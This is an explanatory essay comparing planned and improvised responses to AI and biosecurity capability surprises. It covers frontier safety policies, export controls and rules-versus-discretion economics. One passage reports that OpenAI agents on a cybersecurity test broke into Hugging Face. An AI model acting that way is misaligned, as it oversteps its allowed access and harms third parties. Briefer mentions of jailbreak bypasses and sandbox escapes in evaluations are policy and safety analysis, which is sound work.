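# Planned and improvised responses when a technology's capabilities surprise its regulators

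## Capability surprises and the two ways of answering them

A capability surprise occurs when a technology gains an ability sooner, or in a stronger form, than its overseers had planned for. For example, virologists make a bird flu strain spread through the air between mammals, or an AI model turns out to be unusually good at breaking into software. The overseers may be regulators, research funders or the company that built the technology. They can follow a playbook, a response written before the event that sets out who will do what, and on what evidence, or they can improvise, settling the scope, legal basis or end of the measure only once the surprise has arrived. Two episodes at one AI company, about a year apart, come close to these extremes.

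On 22 May 2025 Anthropic, a US developer of AI models, released Claude Opus 4. The company's published policy already described stronger safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers had not established that Opus 4 had this ability, but they could not rule it out, so the company switched the safeguards on as a precaution. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it might switch them off if further testing showed that the model lacked the ability.

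On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released three days earlier. It gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute, and it logged the first failure at 9:59pm.

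### What makes something a surprise

The National Research Council's *Responding to Capability Surprise* (2013), a study for the US Navy, defines a surprise as an event or capability "for which preparations are not in place" and which could affect the outcome of a mission. Because the definition does not depend on prediction, a surprise may well be something that somebody saw coming. The study quotes an earlier Pentagon advisory board, which wrote, "Rarely is there a case of true surprise." Reviews after the event nearly always find that someone gave a warning that others did not heed.

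In late 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity reviewed two draft papers by researchers who had mutated the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The controversy revealed that the United States had no general policy for research that makes such viruses more dangerous (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research*). In 2007 the same board had recommended a review process for research open to misuse, but the government did not adopt one until March 2012.

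How much a technology surprises its regulators depends on the regulators as well as the technology. A 2023 executive order had set up a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of safety tests on powerful AI models. The Trump administration rescinded that order in January 2025. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that this discarded a tool meant to reveal the kind of risk the administration would later react to. When Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026, *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game*, published by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, described an administration "caught flat-footed by a capability jump".

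### A scale with few cases at either end

A playbook needs a trigger, the observable condition that starts the planned response. Epstein uses the word for the clause in a research policy that determines which proposals need higher-level review. In AI the trigger is usually a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do. Companies publish these thresholds, and the safeguards each one requires, in frontier safety policies. The AI evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy.

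A company with a written trigger may still have to improvise, as Anthropic did in deciding part of the timing and scope of its response to Opus 4. It had the threshold and the safeguards but could not say whether the model had crossed the threshold, and it had decided to strengthen protections for its next top model before tests could settle the question. The new filters at first applied only to biological weapons, although the threshold covers four kinds of weapon.

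Improvised measures usually build on something that already exists. The June 2026 letter used a procedure in the export regulations by which officials inform a single company that it needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), applying that procedure to an AI model and to remote access was new. Improvised measures also tend to become lasting policy. In January 2012 the bird flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to their work. It ended a year later, as federal officials were finishing a framework for funding such research, and Epstein finds the structure of that framework in every later US policy on enhanced pandemic viruses. The emergency order on Anthropic also turned, at least in part, into a standing arrangement. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, the terms included working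 with the government on protocols for "future models", according to a statement quoted in AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026).

Asking whether there was a plan is therefore less informative than asking which parts of the response somebody had settled beforehand: the trigger, the scope, the legal power, who decides, or how the response ends.

### Three tests

A response is proportionate if it is no broader or more burdensome than is justified by the evidence of danger the responders had at the time. One check is to compare its scope with the stated reason for it. In the June 2026 letter, Lutnick cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters (2026), which saw a copy. But the restriction covered foreigners everywhere, whatever their country or purpose.

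The timing of exemptions is another sign. When the US government stopped funding certain virus research in October 2014, the announcement included a waiver for work "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Anthropic's 2025 safeguards likewise came with exemptions for vetted users. The Commerce Department added its exemptions, for a group of trusted partners and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, two weeks after the order. A late exemption usually means the first version was too broad. Counting late exemptions can mislead, though, because a responder who refuses every request will have none.

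A response is credible if people expect its makers to carry it out as stated, and they then do. Expectations are hard to observe, so the practical test is whether the makers did what they announced. The June letter meets this test very well, because the failure that Willison logged came less than five hours after the letter arrived. The bird flu researchers did worse, announcing a 60-day pause that lasted a year. The longer pause was more cautious, but the first date misled anyone who had planned experiments around it. Legal force makes the test easier to pass, whereas a company that makes a promise about its own product also decides whether to keep it.

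Reversibility takes more checking. A measure is reversible if its makers can lift it quickly, on known conditions, with little lasting damage. An outsider can look up how long the measure lasted, whether its makers stated an exit condition (the finding, date or safeguard that would end it), and what harm remained afterwards. These checks often point to different conclusions. The 2014 funding pause had a stated exit condition, the adoption of a new federal policy after a broad deliberation, but it lasted more than three years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much US medical research, ended it with the *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Even then, officials had not decided the fate of a handful of halted studies, according to the news report *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*.

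The June 2026 controls ended after 18 days. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, John Bailey (2026) complained that two weeks later there was still no official notice of what had triggered them or what had led to their lifting. Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to, but only at the end, too late to help anyone trying to meet the conditions. The length of the controls also doesn't capture the harm to trust. Just Security expected the episode to alarm foreign governments about relying on American AI for anything critical.

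### The cases

| Date | Surprise | Responder | Instrument | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Bird flu virus altered to spread through the air between ferrets | 39 influenza researchers | Voluntary moratorium | About 1 year |
| October 2014 | Safety lapses at leading federal laboratories | US government | Pause in research funding | 3 years 2 months |
| May 2025 | AI model that might help people make weapons | Anthropic | Safeguards from its own policy | No fixed end |
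| June 2026 | Method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards | US Commerce Department | Export-control letter | 18 days |
| June 2026 | Feared cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 | US government | Request to OpenAI to limit release | Under 3 weeks |

The response in the last row is the least formal of the five. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington asked OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, to offer its new model only to vetted partners, and that the company complied.

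The 2014 pause fits the definition of a capability surprise only loosely. It concerned "gain-of-function" research, here meaning work that makes a virus more harmful or more contagious, but the trigger was a run of laboratory lapses, including shipments of live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox virus. Epstein notes that none of these lapses involved modified pandemic viruses. Officials were surprised by how serious the lapses at good laboratories could be. US enforcement against cryptocurrency firms, which deal in digital assets traded on shared ledgers called blockchains, does not fit into a row because it has no single start or end date. Regulators there made policy through a long series of lawsuits and settlements under existing law, which is known as regulation by enforcement.

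### What comparing them can establish

Overseers write plans for hazards they already partly understand, and they improvise when the hazard is unfamiliar or the news comes late. Improvised responses will therefore tend to look worse even if improvising is no worse as a method. The two Anthropic episodes also differ in much besides planning. In May 2025 Anthropic restricted its own product at launch, when it already had its own test results, whereas in June 2026 a government restricted an Anthropic product after release, based on a report by Amazon researchers.

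The hazards also differ. Nobody can recall an escaped virus, whereas Anthropic turned off two models in an evening. Three years without funding might be reasonable to guard against the first kind of accident, while 18 days might be excessive for the second, so we can't rank the responses by the duration column alone.

If a government restricts a model and no attack follows, the restriction may have worked or may have been unnecessary, and the absence of an attack does not show which. The three tests therefore measure how well people designed and carried out a response, not whether it ultimately succeeded. The drawback is that a clumsy order that did stop a catastrophe would score badly on all three.

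The evidence is also one-sided, because much of the public record on both Anthropic episodes comes from Anthropic, which had reason to present itself as careful in the first and as wronged in the second. For instance, the company reports that every other model it tested, including several weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in the Amazon report. That may well be right, but the government has not published its own assessment for comparison.

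### Panic and the last crisis

The intuition in favour of planning is that people without a plan panic. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, was calling for AI models to undergo something like drug approval; the president's chief of staff backed away from the idea the same evening. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, expect worse if nothing changes. Officials who have prepared no moderate option may have only a crackdown available. They will also act on whatever they happen to hear, which encourages developers to keep quiet about what they find. For some dangers, it may be too late to respond, because vaccines and protective stockpiles take years to prepare and nobody can withdraw a model once its files are on the open internet.

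Sceptics of planning suspect that plans fit the last crisis. In early 2013, while US health officials were preparing and issuing their framework for research on H5N1 bird flu, Chinese authorities reported deaths from a different strain, H7N9. The framework named only H5N1. Leicht and Phillips-Robins may not have meant to support the sceptics, but they write that Mythos was in some ways an easy case, since a few weeks' warning may have been all that defenders needed to patch their software. A playbook based on Mythos would help little against a biological threat. The National Research Council recommended a six-phase framework for handling surprise, but even its scenarios included a "black swan" to which the early phases do not apply.

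The framework did not originally cover the new H7N9 strain, but officials were able to add it to the list in August 2013, six months after issuing the framework, because the criteria and reviewers were already in place. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that triggers go out of date faster than the rest of a plan.

Bailey makes the most practical argument for planning, proposing a "response ladder" that ties each level of severity to an action agreed in advance. Bailey would base the levels on a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic has been developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and describes five bands, from "informational" through low, medium and high to critical, with each band several times more serious than the one below. Bailey also wants settled answers to "who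 decides, on what evidence, with what notice, and with what recourse", early access to new models for government testers, and more money and staff for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Without a shared measure, Bailey argues, officials cannot tell a new danger from an old weakness in a more powerful product, and each improvised decision becomes a precedent for the next.

This would clearly have helped in June 2026, if only by forcing someone to write down a rating and a reason. But Bailey does not say which action belongs on which rung, and most of the disagreement would be about that. The rating could also be disputed. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would rate at or near the bottom of the scale and call for very little response, but Anthropic helped write the scale, and officials with their own evidence might have rated the finding higher. The scale covers only jailbreaks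 that unlock cyberattack skills, so it would have no rung for a model that turned out to be dangerous in biology, or dangerous without any jailbreak.

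## Deciding what to settle in advance

A response ladder like Bailey's commits officials to an action before they know the details of the danger. At first sight this can only hurt them, because uncommitted officials could still do what the plan would have recommended, or something else if that looked better at the time. Economists long reasoned this way about central banks. Fischer recounts in *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* that discretion seemed to dominate rules until 1977, because a central bank could adopt any good policy without a rule requiring it.

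### Why a free hand can give worse results

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that policymakers who always pick the best available action can end up worse off than policymakers who follow a rule. They assumed that the policymakers understood the effects of their actions and had a fixed, agreed goal, so the result does not depend on incompetence or corruption. The cause is time inconsistency, which means that even if making a promise is the best choice today, keeping it may not be the best choice later.

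Their simplest example is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody build houses. If everybody knew the government would never build dams and levees there, nobody would move in. But once houses are standing, it makes sense to protect them. People foresee this and build there, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

The mathematics needs only two periods. Let S be social welfare, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period, and π₂ the policy in the second. People's choices follow the functions X₁ and X₂, and X₁ depends on the policy they expect. A policymaker who decides in the second period takes x₁ as settled and picks π₂ so that

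(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A policymaker who could commit beforehand would also count the effect of π₂ on what people do in the first period:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

A policymaker with discretion ignores the last term, which is the effect of expected policy on early behaviour (building houses, in the flood plain example) multiplied by the value of that behaviour to society. If this term is zero, a binding promise has no advantage over discretion.

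An AI developer deciding how much testing to do before release is much like the house builder. If it expects that officials will not dare to switch off a model that many customers rely on, it has less reason to be careful. Kydland and Prescott's patent example also applies to reporting dangers. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it, but inventors who expect that will invent less. Similarly, once a company has reported a dangerous ability, officials may think it best to impose severe restrictions, and companies that expect this will report less.

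Kydland and Prescott stress that economic planning is "not a game against nature", but a capability surprise partly is one. A research funder's policy does not make a flu virus less contagious. Commitment can influence only people who see the issue coming. If the developers are as surprised as the regulators, they could not have adjusted to a rule about that particular ability, and the extra term shrinks towards zero. Developers can still adjust general habits, such as testing thoroughly before release, in response to what they expect.

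In the paper, policymakers can also handle uncertainty by making each decision depend on what they later observe. This works if they can list the possible observations beforehand, but a capability that surprises everyone won't be on the list. Kydland and Prescott advised adopting simple rules that are slow to change "in all but emergency situations", and they suggested that new rules from Congress take effect only after two years. Officials will usually call a capability surprise an emergency, so this advice is little help in deciding how to respond to one.

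Later work also narrowed the case for rules. Orphanides (1999), at the US Federal Reserve, dropped the assumption that a central bank's goals for prices and employment fundamentally conflict. Without that assumption, a rule is best only in some circumstances if discretion brings useful flexibility.

The game theorist Thomas Schelling came to the idea of commitment through bargaining, two decades before Kydland and Prescott. *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, his short retrospective, traces the idea to graduate school and its examples to his years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Power over an adversary may depend on "the power to bind oneself". A negotiator who gives up the ability to retreat leaves the other side to choose between giving way and having no deal.

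A commitment can change the other side's behavior only if they learn of it in time and believe it is irreversible. A secret plan might save officials time, but it cannot change how developers behave. An irreversible commitment also makes it hard for regulators to lift a restriction after a false alarm.

### When a rule is worth writing

Rules can be useful even when nobody needs deterring, because they save work. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. A speed limit is a rule, since drivers know the number before they set off. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, since a court decides afterward what was unreasonable. Rules take more work to write because somebody has to investigate beforehand, but standards take more work to use because drivers have to guess what a court would decide, and the court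 has to work it out. A rule is therefore more likely to save work overall when the same situation comes up often.

By this reckoning, capability surprises seem poorly suited to rules. They are rare and differ a lot from one another, so a detailed rule for one may never apply again. But the comparison mostly covers the effort of finding the right answer, so it suits courts that can take months over a case better than officials who have days. In an emergency, harm may also build up while officials look for the answer.

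Whenever a technology shows a dangerous new ability, somebody has to take charge, contact the developer, check the evidence and hear objections. It makes sense to write rules for these steps in advance, even if no dangerous ability ever appears twice.

Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can be simple or complex, and so can a standard. An overly simple rule may be the reason for the common complaint that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. Writing the same simple test after the event would not fix the problem.

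### Waiting, and what it costs

Conservation economics gives a reason to delay irreversible acts. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wild area when its value is uncertain and development is permanent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing a valley is worth 60, and that preserving it will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal odds. Preservation is worth 50 on average, so an owner who has to decide now does better to develop. An owner who can wait to learn what preservation is worth can preserve the valley in the good case and develop it in the bad one, for an average of 80. Waiting is worth 20 more than developing at once, minus any loss from the delay. Economists call this gain quasi-option value, and it exists even for an owner who doesn't mind risk.

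The argument supports delaying the release of a model's files, or an experiment that might create a more contagious virus. It depends on the assumptions that waiting brings information and that only one of the choices is permanent. After a capability surprise, either assumption can fail. If the model is already in use, leaving it alone no longer keeps every option open, because harm may be accumulating. Restricting it can do lasting damage too, for instance if research teams break up or customers leave for good. A restriction can also slow learning when it excludes the people who would have tested the model. Officials who pause something without paying for tests may know little more when the pause ends.

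Waiting also makes a technology harder to control, a problem the historian of science David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build social and economic life around it.

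Collingridge's answer was to prefer technologies and decisions that are easy to correct. People can find and fix mistakes in them quickly, and they have a low "control cost", the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. Collingridge listed long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure as warning signs.

The data centres behind advanced AI show all of these signs, yet Anthropic turned off Fable 5 within hours. So the dilemma applies unevenly to AI. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still control it quickly at a late stage, but if the company publishes the model's files, control may be impossible from the first day. In Collingridge's sequence, knowledge also grows over time as control gets harder, whereas a surprise can reveal much of it at once. For AI, the most useful thing to settle early may therefore be how a model is released,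 because that determines whether any later response can work.

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge recommends involving the people a technology affects, but does not explain how to identify them or give them real influence over decisions. A playbook that names a decision-maker but gives affected users no way to object would have the same gap.

### Rules with a way out

An escape clause lets a policymaker promise to follow a rule in ordinary times but depart from it in extreme ones, subject to a penalty. In a 1992 model by the political economist Susanne Lohmann, a government appoints a central banker who is especially averse to inflation, but can dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times the penalty deters the government from interfering, and inflation stays low. In an extreme shock, dismissal becomes a serious threat, and the banker gives the government more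 of what it wants.

If the penalty for using the escape clause is too low, the rule hardly binds, and if it is too high, the clause is useless in a real emergency. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan describe the same trade-off for governments that promise to hold their currency at a set value in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (1992). A stronger commitment carries a larger penalty when broken, and they see this as a key reason why policymakers avoid strong commitments.

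An escape clause also depends on people roughly agreeing about what counts as extreme. In June 2026, the Commerce Department acted as though the Amazon finding was an emergency, while Anthropic considered it minor. The clause can backfire if people doubt that the policymaker will use it sparingly. Research on European exchange rates found that a system with an escape clause could work well but could also do far worse than a permanently fixed rate. Speculators who expect a government to abandon its promised rate can make that rate so expensive to defend that the government abandons it.

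In a later paper, *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, Lohmann looks for a solution in audience costs, the penalties that onlookers impose on an institution that breaks its word. This is an argument for requiring regulators to announce when they depart from a plan and give their reasons, so that people can tell a justified exception from a convenient one.

### A worked comparison

These arguments conflict, and a small calculation with invented numbers helps show what the choice depends on. Regulators receive a warning about a new ability, and the danger is real with probability p = 0.1. A real danger does harm H = 1000 if unchecked, and a needless restriction does harm C = 100. Doing nothing would therefore cause an average harm of 0.1 × 1000 = 100.

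A planned trigger acts at once but crudely. It misses 10% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 20% of harmless cases:

planned loss = 0.1 × 0.10 × 1000 + 0.9 × 0.20 × 100 = 10 + 18 = 28

Officials who improvise look more carefully, so they miss only 5% of real dangers and raise a false alarm in only 5% of harmless cases. But a share d of the harm lands before they act:

improvised loss = 0.1 × [d + (1 − d) × 0.05] × 1000 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 9.5 + 95d

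At d = 0.2 this is 28.5, almost the same as the plan. The two are equal when 95d = 18.5, so the break-even d is about 0.195. Officials should improvise if they can act before roughly a fifth of the harm has occurred, and otherwise use the trigger. The table shows the effect of changing other parts of the example.

| Change to the example | Planned loss | Improvised loss at d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
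| None | 28 | 28.5 |
| Officials abandon the plan 10% of the time | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| Needless restrictions cost twice as much | 46 | 33 |
| The trigger cannot detect a fifth of real dangers | 46 | 28.5 |
| The danger is real in 1% of cases | 20.8 | 7.4 |
| A quick review follows each restriction | 19 | 28.9 |

The second row is about credibility. In *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003) measure credibility by the probability that a policymaker gives in to temptation and abandons the plan. If that probability is 10%, and abandoning the plan leaves the danger unchecked, the plan's expected loss is 0.9 × 28 + 0.1 × 100 = 35.2. At d = 0.2, even a 1% chance of abandonment makes improvising better. When improvisers are slower, at d = 0.3, their loss is 38, and the plan stays ahead until the chance of abandonment reaches about 14%. Schaumburg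 and Tambalotti keep the probability constant, which favors the plan. In practice, people are most tempted to drop a promise when keeping it is expensive, for example when the dangerous model is also the company's best-selling one.

Doubling C represents restrictions that stay in place after the reason for them has gone. This hurts the plan more, because the plan produces four times as many false alarms. If only the improvised measure stays in place too long, the plan does better, 28 against 33. A plan that relies on a sensitive trigger therefore needs a good way to lift restrictions more than an improvised response does.

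In the fourth row, a fifth of real dangers are of a kind the trigger was not designed to detect. It also misses 10% of the rest, so it misses 28% in all. This is the true capability surprise, and it worsens the plan's results as much as doubling C does. Officials could recover much of the loss by continuing to improvise when the trigger does not fire.

The fifth row suggests that people should not write automatic triggers for every conceivable danger. When only 1% of warnings are real, the trigger results in a loss of 20.8, compared with 10 for doing nothing.

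In the last row, review reduces the loss from each needless restriction to 25, but reviewers wrongly lift 5% of the justified ones. The planned loss drops to 10 + 4.5 + 4.5 = 19, while improvisers gain nothing because they have few false alarms to correct. Even in the original example, only a third of the planned trigger's alarms are real, so it makes much more sense for a trigger to start a light measure that a reviewer can quickly undo than a lasting ban.

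The calculation assigns no loss to justified restrictions, and it assumes that officials know their own error rates, which they rarely do for a new hazard. It also holds p fixed, as if developers did not respond to the regulator's choice. If developers who expect a slow, improvised response take less care, and p rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the loss from improvising rises from 28.5 to 33.2, and the plan again has the lower loss.

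### A checklist

| Question | Settle early | Leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A named official, a deputy, and someone to hear appeals | Which outside experts to consult |
| On what evidence? | What a warning must contain, who checks it, and by when | The full list of dangerous abilities |
| What happens first? | A narrow, short default step | Any broader or longer measure |
| How does it end? | A review date, and who must show what to lift or extend the measure | Which particular safeguards will be good enough |

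The middle column holds the parts that are much the same in every surprise. Settling them early also reduces d, because officials do not lose the first days arguing about who is in charge. The parts in the right-hand column depend on facts that nobody has before the event. The named official should be able to skip the default step, but only with a published reason.

The evidence row is the hardest to get right. If regulators require very strong proof before acting, they will miss real dangers, but if they act on any alarming report, most of their restrictions will be needless. AI companies' capability thresholds and banks' capital triggers are both attempts to settle the evidence in advance. The bank triggers are easier to set because capital can be measured in money.

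### Writing if-then rules into law

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards will be in place. Transformer, a publication covering AI policy, argued for such commitments during the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. For example, if a model could stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer might have to show that determined users reliably fail to get that advice and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the model. People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can accept the same commitment, because if the capability never appears, the developer has to do little more than write a plan and run regular tests.

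But Transformer thought it was too early to write particular commitments into law, because too little was known about which capabilities to look for, how to test for them and what safeguards would work. It preferred the approach of SB 1047, which would have required companies to write and keep commitments without dictating their contents, with official guidance on the specifics. It did not want to rely on voluntary promises, which it expected companies to ignore under competitive pressure.

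Some of what was unknown then is now known, but testing is still a problem, as the Opus 4 case showed. A law that required safeguards only after a capability was proven would not have required any for Opus 4, while a law that required them on any suspicion could have applied to many harmless models.

Fixing the list itself in advance is also risky. If the bird flu framework had been a statute, health officials would have had to wait for Congress to add H7N9. Waiting also has option value, because a government that keeps its discretion can still adopt a rule later, when it knows more.

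The strongest reply comes from Kydland and Prescott. If companies write their own commitments and can revise them whenever they like, they keep the discretion that commitment was supposed to remove, and they will be most tempted to use it just before a profitable release. Requiring companies to give public notice before weakening a commitment would help, while reducing flexibility only slightly.

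Timing is the other difficulty. Kydland and Prescott wanted a two-year delay because it would stop legislators from changing the rules to suit the moment. Transformer warned that with a delay of the same length, a law may come too late if legislators begin only when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Legislators can address both concerns if they now pass the parts of the law that should change slowly, including who has authority, the duty to keep a published plan and the right to appeal, and let a regulator update the list of capabilities and safeguards within weeks.

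## Writing triggers and responses into AI companies' safety policies

California, New York and the European Union have begun requiring leading AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but the companies still choose the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) noted these requirements when it rewrote its own policy in February.

Frontier safety policies grew out of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a US foreign-policy think tank. In his version, the developer promises to delay release or further development if its safeguards are not ready. He thought the best models of 2024 were probably too weak to add much to the danger of a chemical or biological attack, so he was writing about the future. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have acted on their triggers at least five times.

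### The parts of a frontier safety policy

Karnofsky's worked example begins with a threat model, an account of how the harm would occur. Few people can make a biological weapon because few have the expertise, but many more could do so with an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser. Karnofsky calls the capability threshold a tripwire, and sets it at the point where the model's advice would give a malicious user a substantial chance of succeeding.

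Someone then has to test whether a model has reached that point. The ideal experiment would give people without expertise some basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it in a laboratory with a harmless organism that is about as hard to work with as a dangerous one. They can also have a human expert play a future AI over a chat channel to learn where people get stuck. These studies are slow and expensive, so most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as sets of questions about biology.

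Answering questions is easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly on the simple tests would probably be a poor adviser. One that does well might be a good adviser, or it might have memorised similar questions. Testers can therefore use these tests to clear a weak model, but not to establish that a strong one is dangerous. Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer by turning on safeguards when tests suggest that a model is close to having the dangerous capability.

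The safeguards have to cover theft as well as misuse. A company can filter users' requests and train its model to refuse dangerous ones, but anyone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run it without the filters and retrain it to comply.

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who usually make the final decision about a model's risks are also responsible for selling it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on how little Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models. Under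 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders makes a recommendation, top executives accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them.

In August 2026, OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the team's duties among other units, as Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*.

### One hazard in three policies

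Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds for biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could help people with little training make known weapons, and the higher one covers models that could help create new weapons.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy weapons that could be catastrophic | Model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats |
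| Response | Maintain or improve the safeguards from May 2025 | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Higher threshold | Model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 | Model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat itself using laboratory equipment |
| Response | Extend the same safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers | "Halt further development" until the company has specified good enough safeguards |

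OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. It also distinguished between low and medium levels until April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

When Karnofsky compared the three companies in 2024, Google DeepMind's framework had a similar threshold but did not tie it to particular safeguards. The company would choose safeguards case by case, and planned to be more specific in a later version. If the safeguards were not ready, it would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", an alternative that made the promise much weaker.

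A new model often helps only slightly more than the one before it, so a company that compares each model with its predecessor might never find a significant increase. OpenAI instead compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses the AI models of 2023 as its baseline for new weapons but gives no baseline year for known weapons.

The policies differ most in how they respond to the graver danger. OpenAI promises to stop, but it will write the standard for resuming itself. Anthropic promises to apply its existing safeguards more widely. It also recommends a tougher standard for the whole industry, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model, but it says it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations alone.

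### What happened when companies acted

| Date | Company | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Help with weapons for people with basic training | Could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | High, biology | No definitive evidence, treated as High to be safe |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | High, cybersecurity | Treated as High |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity | Could not rule it out at first, then working attacks on well-protected software |
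| November 2026 | Anthropic | Automated AI research | Forecasts about future models |

Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 had a basis in its written rules. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect that month, ordinary safeguards were enough only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic therefore had to show that the model was safe.

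In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, already expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach High in biology, Fortune (2025) reported. The next month OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and use software on a user's behalf, and treated it as High. OpenAI's system card for the product called this a precaution, since the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

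Cyberattacks are easier to test than biological weapons, because testers can ask a model to break into a real program and see whether it succeeds. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

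More than three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave positive evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and, starting from an ordinary user account, took full control of a hardened operating system.

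The framework called for a halt in development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security rules and continued the rest. It also stopped one kind of training for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That pause followed a separate July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A large training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after formally placing it at the Critical level, and initially limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

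OpenAI could argue that it kept its promise, because it announced stricter controls on the same day as the warning and so met the condition for continuing almost at once. Anyone who expected a full stop, followed by a published standard, would conclude that OpenAI carried out only part of its plan. Even so, monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, and OpenAI delayed parts of its most important project.

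Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

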